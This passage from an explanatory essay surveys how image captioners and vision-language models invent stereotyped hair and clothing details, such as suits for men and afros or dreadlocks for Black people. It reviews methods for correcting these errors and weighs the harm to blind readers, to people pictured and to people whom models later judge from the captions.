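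Ordinary caption scores, which measure similarity to human captions, are no better for this purpose. In *Mitigating Gender Bias in Captioning Systems*, Tang, Du and colleagues (2021) tested a captioner that scored well even though it described 27 percent of the women as men. An invented tie changes only a word or two, so a caption containing one could easily score well too.

### Training without gender words

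Bhargava took a more direct approach and removed gender from the COCO captions used to train the captioner. "Man" and "woman" became "person", and "boy" and "girl" became "youngster". After this training, the word "man" could no longer lead the captioner to add "suit".

A separate classifier then restored the gender words. It received only the part of the picture that contained the person and labeled them male, female or indeterminate. The classifier was right for 83 percent of the women, compared with 66 percent for the original captioner, and the two did equally well for men. It was much worse at leaving gender open, and of 133 people whom most human writers had described with neutral words, it labeled 70 male or female. It also relied on hand-drawn outlines of the figures, which a new photograph would not have.

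To test the whole method, Bhargava collected 113 pictures of women and 69 of men that went against the usual associations in COCO, such as women with snowboards and men knitting. The scores below are for CIDEr, a common measure of how closely a caption resembles those written by people.

| Pictures | Original captioner | Gender removed and restored |
|---|---|---|
| Women in unusual contexts | 0.768 | 0.842 |
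| Men in unusual contexts | 0.705 | 0.827 |
| Whole test set | 0.902 | 0.893 |

The captions also improved when Bhargava made the gender words neutral in both sets before scoring them, so the improvement was not limited to "man" and "woman". Scores on the whole test set fell only slightly. But Bhargava did not score clothing separately, and some of the printed captions still show the earlier problem, including one from the new captioner that reads "glasses and a tie and a tie".

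Removing gender words can also spread an invention to everyone. In the earlier made-up example, "suit" had a 16 percent chance after "a man in a" and 1 percent after "a woman in a". If the phrase about men is twice as common in training, then after "a person in a" the chance becomes

(2 × 16% + 1 × 1%) / 3 = 11%

The difference between men and women disappears, but the chance for women rises from 1 to 11 percent. If the captioner described equal numbers of men and women, the average would rise from 8.5 to 11 percent. The picture would change these probabilities and could bring back some of the difference, because the captioner can still learn to connect a masculine appearance with "suit". Bhargava acknowledges that neutral training may only make this kind of error more consistent between men and women, and that solving it would require changing the captioner's design or training objective.

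### Subtracting what the model expects

Retraining a large vision-language model is expensive, so many newer corrections change only how it chooses words. In contrastive decoding, the model scores possible words once with the real picture and once with a worse input, then part of the second set of scores is subtracted from the first. The idea is that a word that scores just as well without a clear picture probably comes from the language prior.

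The input can be made worse in several ways. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (2023) adds random noise to the picture. *DAMRO* (2024) describes a variant that uses no picture at all, and one that adds a misleading instruction. The calculation is the same in each case:

new score = score with picture + α × (score with picture − score with worse input)

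The scores are the raw numbers the model turns into probabilities, and α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose α is 1 and the picture shows a man in a blue shirt, partly in shadow. The model has written "a man in a" so far. The table gives hypothetical scores for two captioners.

| Captioner | Word | Real picture | Noisy picture | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects a suit after "man" | suit | 3.0 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
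| Expects a suit after "man" | blue | 2.8 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| Expects a suit from the man's appearance | suit | 3.0 | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| Expects a suit from the man's appearance | blue | 2.8 | 2.0 | 3.6 |

The correction works for the captioner that relies on the word "man". That word is present in both runs, so it still raises the score for "suit" despite the noise, and the method subtracts that effect. The other captioner links suits to the man's face or build. The noise hides these, so the score for "suit" drops. The method treats the drop as evidence that the picture supports the word, which makes the invented suit more likely.

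This could be a serious problem for hairstyles. Human captions seldom mention race, so a captioner trained on them may connect dreadlocks with a person's skin or face without first mentioning race. Subtracting the language prior would leave that connection in place and could strengthen it. The published tests cover objects, not hair or clothing, so they don't settle whether this happens.

In *CONCOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) explain that the method favours a correct word over a wrong one only if the worse input lowers the correct word's score by more. They also compared four versions of the method on yes/no questions about objects, and found that a correction can change true and false answers together.

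| Method | "Yes" when the object is present | "Yes" when it is absent |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 74.4% | 8.1% |
| VCD (noisy picture) | 76.6% | 10.4% |
| SID (least useful parts of the picture) | 78.3% | 8.9% |
| ICD (misleading instruction) | 72.9% | 7.0% |
| AvisC (picture altered using attention) | 76.0% | 7.0% |

Only AvisC improved both figures. VCD and SID raised the rate of "yes" answers whether or not the object was there, while ICD lowered it. SID still had the highest overall accuracy, slightly above AvisC, because its extra correct answers outnumbered its extra mistakes.

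Several researchers doubt that the subtraction helps. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) argued that the gains on such benchmarks were misleading. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) extended the criticism to captions, finding that the subtraction raised the scores of hallucinated objects about as often as it lowered them. Replacing the subtraction with random numbers of similar size gave results that were as good or better.

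They traced most of the improvement in captions to an accompanying rule, which discards every word whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely word's. The model then chooses the most likely word more often, which reduces mistakes about objects in general.

The same rule could do harm with stereotyped clothes. In the earlier example of a blurred man, "suit" had a probability of 15 percent, "blue" 14, "black" 13 and "red" 8, and no other word had more than 5. If the rule discards every word below half the top probability, only those four remain. Their probabilities added up to 50 percent, so the chance of "suit" doubles to 30 percent.

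Contrastive decoding also takes much longer, because the model must process a second, distorted picture, and subtracting the language prior can make the text less coherent (*ClearSight*, 2025).

### Averaging over different versions of the person

*Mitigating Bias in Large Vision-Language Models via Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses social bias, not hallucination. Its method works out what the model would write if the person belonged to another group, then combines the answers.

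The researchers first used 1,000 photographs per group to learn which direction in the model's picture vectors separates, for example, women from men. For each new photograph, the method leaves the picture itself unedited but shifts its vectors towards the other group, then runs the language model on both the original and the shifted vectors. It finds the layer of the language model where the two sets of predictions differ most, combines the scores from that layer and uses the result to choose the next word. For race, it makes one shifted version for each of the other groups.

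On the photographs from *VisBias*, the method reduced the difference in three models' use of stereotypical words for men and women by an average of 38 percent. It increased the time LLaVA-1.5 took to write 128 tokens from 5.5 to 7.8 seconds. Accuracy on one general test fell by about 1 percentage point on average, and on another it rose for two of the three models. The method needs access to a model's internal calculations, so customers of a closed commercial model could not add it themselves.

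Xiao and colleagues did not check whether the descriptions of hair and clothing were accurate. In their example, a photograph of a female chief executive, LLaVA-1.5 originally described a brown jacket, a white shirt and long dark hair, then added that she was "dressed in a suit and tie". After the correction, it described a pink and white outfit, earrings and a ponytail. It also dropped the tie and the word "attractive", and the researchers count the removal of "attractive" as a success. But a brown jacket and a pink and white outfit can hardly both be right, so the correction either fixed a mistake about her clothes or introduced one.

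A simplified calculation shows what averaging would do to hairstyles. Captioner C, from the earlier two-by-two test, invented an afro for 15 percent of Black men with shaved heads and 1 percent of white men with shaved heads. Suppose the method could change a man's perceived race perfectly and gave both versions equal weight. Averaging raw scores means taking the square root of the product of the odds:

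√(0.15/0.85 × 0.01/0.99) = 0.042

This corresponds to a probability of about 4 percent for everyone. Captions of Black men would contain far fewer invented afros, and captions of white men would contain four times as many. For men who really had afros, the mention rates of 80 and 55 percent would both become 69 percent.

Shifting a picture along the direction that separates women from men could also change the hair the model describes. Women in the training photographs probably have longer hair than men on average, so that direction may include hair length.

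### Preferred captions and careful prompts

Developers can also train a model on pairs of captions for the same picture, one preferred and one rejected. For a picture of a man with a shaved head, the preferred caption might be "a man with a shaved head" and the rejected one "a man with locs". A common version of this training, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the model's probability for the preferred caption relative to the rejected one.

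If "locs" appears only in the rejected captions of the training pairs, the easiest thing for the model to learn is to avoid the word. The training set therefore also needs pictures of people with locs, where the preferred caption mentions the locs and the rejected one gives another hairstyle.

DPO can also damage other answers. It widens the gap between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected captions, but both can fall as long as the rejected one falls further, and some other text then becomes more likely. *Decoupling Contrastive Decoding* (2025) describes one case in which DPO corrected a hallucination in a scene with a table, and another in which the model began questioning itself and switched to Japanese. The DPO-trained model also got a question wrong that the original LLaVA-1.5 had answered correctly. These are individual cases, and they do not measure invented hair or clothing.

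Rewarding captions for resembling human ones is also risky. Tang and colleagues compared captioners with and without this training. Similarity scores rose with the training, but in three of the four captioners, so did the share of women described as men, by an average of 5 percentage points.

Changing the prompt is the easiest correction. In *Strike a POSE* (2026), a study of bias in image generators, the researchers told a vision-language model to describe only what was visible, to call the subject "the person" and never to infer gender, age or race. They asked separately about clothes and grooming, along with six other topics. The prompt is worth trying, but they used it to compare generated pictures and did not test whether it reduced invented attributes.

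Asking about hair in every picture could produce more invented hairstyles, since the model has to write something even when the head is out of frame. The prompt should say that "not visible" is an acceptable answer. A general request for fairness probably isn't enough. In tests by Xiao and colleagues, asking a model to remove bias from its first description reduced the difference in stereotypical words by only 3 to 14 percent.

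### Invention and erasure

The simplest way to stop a captioner from inventing afros is to block the word "afro". This would reduce its false-mention rate for afros to zero, but the captioner would also miss every real afro.

The table shows what this would mean for captioner C, assuming 1,000 pictures of Black men, 200 with afros and 800 with shaved heads. The last row is for a checker assumed to keep 95 percent of the correct mentions and remove 90 percent of the false ones.

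| Correction | Real afros mentioned (of 200) | Afros invented (of 800) | Share of mentions that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 160 | 120 | 57% |
| Never write "afro" | 0 | 0 | no mentions |
| Delete half of all mentions at random | 80 | 60 | 57% |
| Average the Black and white versions | 138 | 32 | 81% |
| Check each mention against the picture | 152 | 12 | 93% |

Deleting half of the mentions of hair and clothing at random halves the number of inventions, but it also removes half of the correct descriptions and leaves the captioner no better at telling an afro from a shaved head. Counting only false mentions would therefore make it look like a success. Shorter captions can reduce errors in the same way, by leaving out details, just as enriched training captions increased errors partly by adding them.

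Most of the correct descriptions lost would be of Black people. If 10 of 1,000 white men had afros, banning the word "afro" would remove five or six correct descriptions of white men and 160 of Black men. Banning "locs" or "braids" would have a similar effect, while words such as "ponytail" and "blonde" would still be allowed. The captions would then describe white people's hair in more detail than Black people's, even though they would contain no false statements about anyone.

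Less specific words are a possible compromise. "Jacket" is safer than "suit" when the trousers are out of frame, and "curly hair" is safer than "afro" when the shape is unclear. But when the picture is clear, vaguer words leave out visible detail, and the loss is unequal if captions use them for only some groups. A test should therefore record whether a caption names the hairstyle, not only whether its description of the hair is accurate.

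*BioPro* (2025), a method for correcting gender bias, sets a useful standard for gender words. When a person's gender is unclear, the caption should contain no gender word, and when it is clear, the correction should not change the probability of the right word. By the same standard, a correction for locs should remove the word from captions of people whose hair is hidden or in another style, while keeping it just as common in captions of people who have locs.

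Checking this takes more pictures of the hairstyle than most collections contain. Suppose a correction lowers the rate of correct mentions from 80 to 76 percent, as in the last row of the table. If the two rates came from separate samples of 200 pictures of afros each, the difference would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, twice the loss itself. Running the captioner on the same 200 pictures before and after the correction would usually narrow the margin.

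## Who is harmed when a caption invents someone's appearance?

Blind and low-vision people are especially vulnerable to captions that invent hairstyles and clothes, because many of them have only the caption to rely on. These inventions can also harm the person in the photograph and anyone whom another AI system later evaluates using the caption.

### Readers who cannot check the picture

*Beyond Visual Perception* (2025) is about visually impaired people who use AI models on their phones, and it summarises earlier research on what such readers want from image descriptions. They generally wanted to know people's gender, while other details mattered only in some places, such as hair colour on dating websites.

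Bennett, Gleason and colleagues (2021), in *It's Complicated*, interviewed 25 people who use screen readers, software that reads the text on a screen aloud. All were people of colour, non-binary or transgender, so they could speak both as readers of descriptions and as members of groups that software often misidentifies. They wanted to know more about other people's appearance than descriptions usually told them. Nineteen said this was especially important in conversations about identity, such as race or disability. Some also wanted it for shopping. One participant with wavy, frizzy hair trusted hair products less if they were aimed at people with different hair. A caption that misdescribed the hair of a model in an advertisement could lead a shopper like her to the wrong product.

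But they didn't want race and gender in every description. Several worried that constant mentions would emphasize appearance more than a sighted person would at a glance.

Of the 21 participants who wrote descriptions for their own photographs, 20 regularly mentioned what they were wearing. Only three regularly mentioned their race, gender and disabilities, and most of the others assumed that their friends already knew what they looked like. Some would say more to strangers. One woman wanted event organisers to mention her cane, her skin colour, her type of hair and the colour of her dress. When a caption invents a garment or hairstyle, it replaces details that people may have chosen with care.

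Nineteen of the 25 participants knew that others had misrepresented them, mostly by getting their race or gender wrong, and 13 said this had affected them significantly. It had affected nine of the 11 non-binary and transgender participants but only four of the 17 people of colour. These experiences are not direct evidence about invented hair or clothes, which may bother people less unless they also suggest the wrong race or gender. Bennett and colleagues also recruited through activist groups and acknowledge that their participants were probably more open to discussing identity than a random sample.

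More recent evidence suggests that many users wouldn't discover an invented detail. Garg, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *It's trained by non-disabled people*, surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people in the United States who used AI to describe pictures. The survey was about products such as food and toiletries. 77 percent used Be My AI, an app for blind people, to identify them, and 38 percent used ChatGPT. More than half checked the results with a sighted person "rarely" or less often.

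The researchers then tested four vision-language models on 1,859 photographs of products that blind people had taken. The best model, GPT-4.1, identified 98 percent of the products in good photographs. Its accuracy fell to 75 percent when the photographs had problems such as blur or bad framing, and to 69 percent when they had several at once.

Those figures don't apply directly to people. Identifying a product often means reading small print, which can be illegible in a blurred photograph where a hairstyle would still be easy to recognise. Many of the photographs that blind people find online were also taken by sighted people, so they probably have fewer of these problems. But mistakes about products are easier to discover, because someone who opens a can will usually find out what is in it. A blind person has no similar way to find out that a stranger in a photograph wasn't wearing a tie.

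### Which harms does an invented afro or suit cause?

In *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning*, Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2022) used a list of five representational harms, which arise when descriptions present some social groups less favourably than others and so affect what people believe about those groups. They measured harms to the people pictured, but recognised that captions can also harm readers.

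The table applies the study's definitions to two made-up captions. One gives an afro to a Black man with a shaved head, and the other says a man in a T-shirt is wearing a suit. The verdicts are an interpretation, not findings from the study.

| Harm | Definition | Invented afro | Invented suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyping | Oversimplified beliefs about a group reproduce a harmful hierarchy | Possibly, if people look down on afros | Possibly, if it makes men seem more professional than women |
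| Reifying social groups | A link between a visual feature and a group seems natural, not a product of history and culture | Yes, if the error is common for Black people | Yes, if the error is common for men |
| Erasing | People, attributes or objects associated with a group go unrecognised | Not here, but yes if the man had locs | Not here, but yes if he wore a sherwani, a South Asian coat |
| Denying self-identification | Someone imposes an identity category on a person | Not directly, as an afro is a hairstyle | Not directly, though the word "man" might |
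| Demeaning | A description gives a group lower status and less respect | No | No |

Wang and colleagues classify a false mention of a weapon in a caption about a Black person as demeaning. An afro, by contrast, is an ordinary hairstyle, and treating the word as an insult would itself be prejudiced. Banning "afro" would also harm people who have one by leaving it out of their captions, which is a form of erasure.

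A caption that invents a suit may even flatter the man in the picture. Any disadvantage falls mainly on women, especially if captions leave out the formal clothes they are wearing. Wang and colleagues tested VinVL, a leading captioner at the time, on COCO pictures. After accounting for the size and position of objects, they found that it correctly mentioned ties less often for women than for men, and dresses less often for men than for women. These differences involve omitting real items rather than inventing them, and Wang and colleagues caution that stereotypes may not explain them. In some of the pictures labelled male, for instance, people in the background were wearing the dresses.

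The researchers also looked for false words in 17,360 captions for COCO pictures. They found that 65 percent of the captions contained at least one word that seemed unsupported, and 68 percent of these cases were apparent hallucinations. They call the 65 percent an upper bound because the labels they used as correct answers were incomplete and some ordinary words counted as errors. For example, "street" could count as too specific when the label was "road". People still had to judge which of these cases involved stereotypes.

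### Captions for "human zoo" photographs

Between the 1870s and the 1930s, exhibitions in Europe and the United States put colonised people on public display, often in imitation villages. In July 2024, Alenichev, Shaffer and colleagues gave 100 photographs of these "human zoos" to the captioning tool of the image generator Midjourney (*'We can see a savage'*, 2025).

Several captions described clothes or hair that the researchers found were not in the photographs. Midjourney added loincloths and crowns to its description of people from Dahomey, in present-day Benin. It described Sara Kaba people, from the present-day Central African Republic, as having dreadlocks in a 1931 photograph with the director of the Berlin Zoo. It described Kawesqar people, from present-day Chile, as wearing short trousers made of leaves, with animal skins and heads hanging from their shoulders.

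The dreadlocks are a rare case in which researchers judged that a caption named a Black hairstyle missing from a particular photograph. The audits that compared word counts between groups did not include this check. But Alenichev and colleagues don't describe the people's actual hair, so Midjourney may have mislabelled another hairstyle. Other captions mislabelled traditional clothing as "rags", which is also demeaning.

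The researchers classified 2,000 captions, 20 for each photograph, using their own list of five harms. They found "essentialism" in 41.6 percent of the captions. This category includes stereotypical objects that aren't in the picture, but also broad terms such as "tribal" and "traditional", so the figure doesn't measure how often captions invent clothing. The study gives no separate count of invented clothes or hair.

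The results may not apply to ordinary photographs either. The researchers chose pictures that were widespread online because these were probably in Midjourney's training data. Its captions may therefore repeat what people once wrote about the exhibitions. Some captions also contained phrases typical of image-generation prompts, such as "in the style of", and a tool trained on such prompts may be more likely to embellish. The study didn't include old photographs of white people for comparison, so it can't show how much more often Midjourney invents clothes for colonised people.

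Even so, the examples show a harm specific to historical pictures. Exhibition organisers presented people as savages, but a photograph can preserve evidence against that portrayal, such as the clothes someone actually wore. If an archive used these captions, a search for "loincloth" could return people who never wore one, and a blind reader would get a description closer to the organisers' publicity than to the photograph.

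### When a model judges the person

An invented attribute could do further harm if a model then uses it to judge someone. There is good evidence that visible clothes affect such judgements. For *StylisticBias* (Kolli, Cavelius and colleagues, 2026), researchers generated 500 faces and edited them to change one feature at a time, such as a hairstyle or outfit. Six open vision-language models had to choose between 25 pairs of words for each person, including "wealthy" or "poor" and "honest" or "fraudulent". For each feature, the researchers calculated

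shift = share of favourable answers with the feature − share without it

Business clothes raised the share of favourable answers by 11.7 percentage points for men and 11.1 for women. Part of the increase may have come from the framing, because the pictures of outfits showed the whole body while the originals showed only the head and shoulders. Casual clothes, also shown full-length, raised the share by 4.7 points for both, so business clothes had an advantage over casual ones of about 7 points for men and 6 for women. Worn or distressed clothes lowered the share by 15 to 17 points, depending on the person's age.

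Across all the features, judgements about style and wealth changed most, while those about honesty, loyalty and trustworthiness hardly changed.

Hair mattered less than clothes. Messy hair lowered the share of favourable answers by 5.3 points for men and 6.9 for women, while slicked-back hair changed it by less than one point. Kolli and colleagues also generated pictures with afros and braids but left them out of the judgements to reduce computing, so their results can't show whether these styles help or hurt someone. The faces were also artificial, and the models had to pick one of two words even though a face alone is little evidence of whether someone is honest.

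In *How Reasoning Influences Intersectional Biases in Vision Language Models*, Desai, Roy and Chakraborty (2026) showed five small open models 420 photographs cropped to the face and asked them to choose each person's occupation from a list of 32. For one man, the smaller and larger versions of LLaVA-1.5 both chose "musician" and cited his dreadlocks. The smaller version also cited his facial expression, and the larger his open mouth. For another man, Qwen2.5-VL-3B cited a turban as a reason for choosing "criminal".

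The reason a model gives for an answer may not be what led to it. Qwen2.5-VL-3B cited a smile both when it called a man an engineer and when it called a woman a homemaker, so the smile can't explain the difference. Desai and colleagues suggest that such explanations may be rationalisations after the fact. The dreadlocks example shows that a model can connect the hairstyle with music, but it doesn't show that the model would have given the man a different occupation if his hair had been different.

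Neither study tested invented attributes, but they would probably matter too, especially when a second model receives only the caption. Software that sorted people's profiles using written descriptions alone could not tell an invented suit from a real one. A model that also received the photograph might notice the T-shirt and ignore the mistake. The word "suit" may also have a smaller or larger effect than a picture of one. Researchers could test the effect of an invented garment by asking a model to judge the same caption with and without it.

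As a rough illustration, suppose a captioner invents suits for 3 percent of men and 0.6 percent of women who aren't wearing one, and each invented suit raises the share of favourable answers by 7 points. Men would gain an average of 0.21 points and women 0.04, a difference of only about 0.17 points. But the few people given an invented suit would each gain the full 7 points.

### Are these errors too small to matter?

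Many of these errors are trivial on their own. If a blind person hears that a stranger at a party wore a tie when he didn't, the mistake probably has no consequences. Some people don't mind larger mistakes either. In interviews by Bennett and colleagues, six of the 19 participants who had been misrepresented said it hadn't affected them significantly. A captioner that sometimes invents a tie may also be far more useful than no description, and blind people still come across many pictures that have none.

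Repetition matters because stereotyped errors don't cancel out. Suppose a blind reader hears captions for pictures of 1,000 Black men, 100 of whom have dreadlocks. If the captioner mentions all 100 correctly and invents dreadlocks for 10 percent of the others, the reader will hear about dreadlocks 190 times, and they will seem almost twice as common as they are. A popular captioner can repeat the same mistake for millions of readers, while the mistakes of human writers vary from one writer to another. Its captions may also become training data for later models.

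None of these studies measured whether invented details change what readers believe, but the interviews suggest that descriptions can influence how blind people imagine appearance, including their own. When creating a cartoon avatar, one participant relied partly on how people talk about Asian people in general.

Repetition also affects the people in the pictures. Take captioner C from the two-by-two test, with its false-mention rates for afros of 15 percent for Black men and 1 percent for white men. If each man has a shaved head and posts 20 photographs and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one invented afro is

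1 − 0.85²⁰ = 96 percent for a Black man

1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18 percent for a white man

On average, the Black man would receive three false captions and the white man 0.2. Real errors probably aren't independent, since the same face and surroundings may lead the model to repeat a mistake. Some people would then repeatedly be described as having an afro they don't have, while others would never have the problem.
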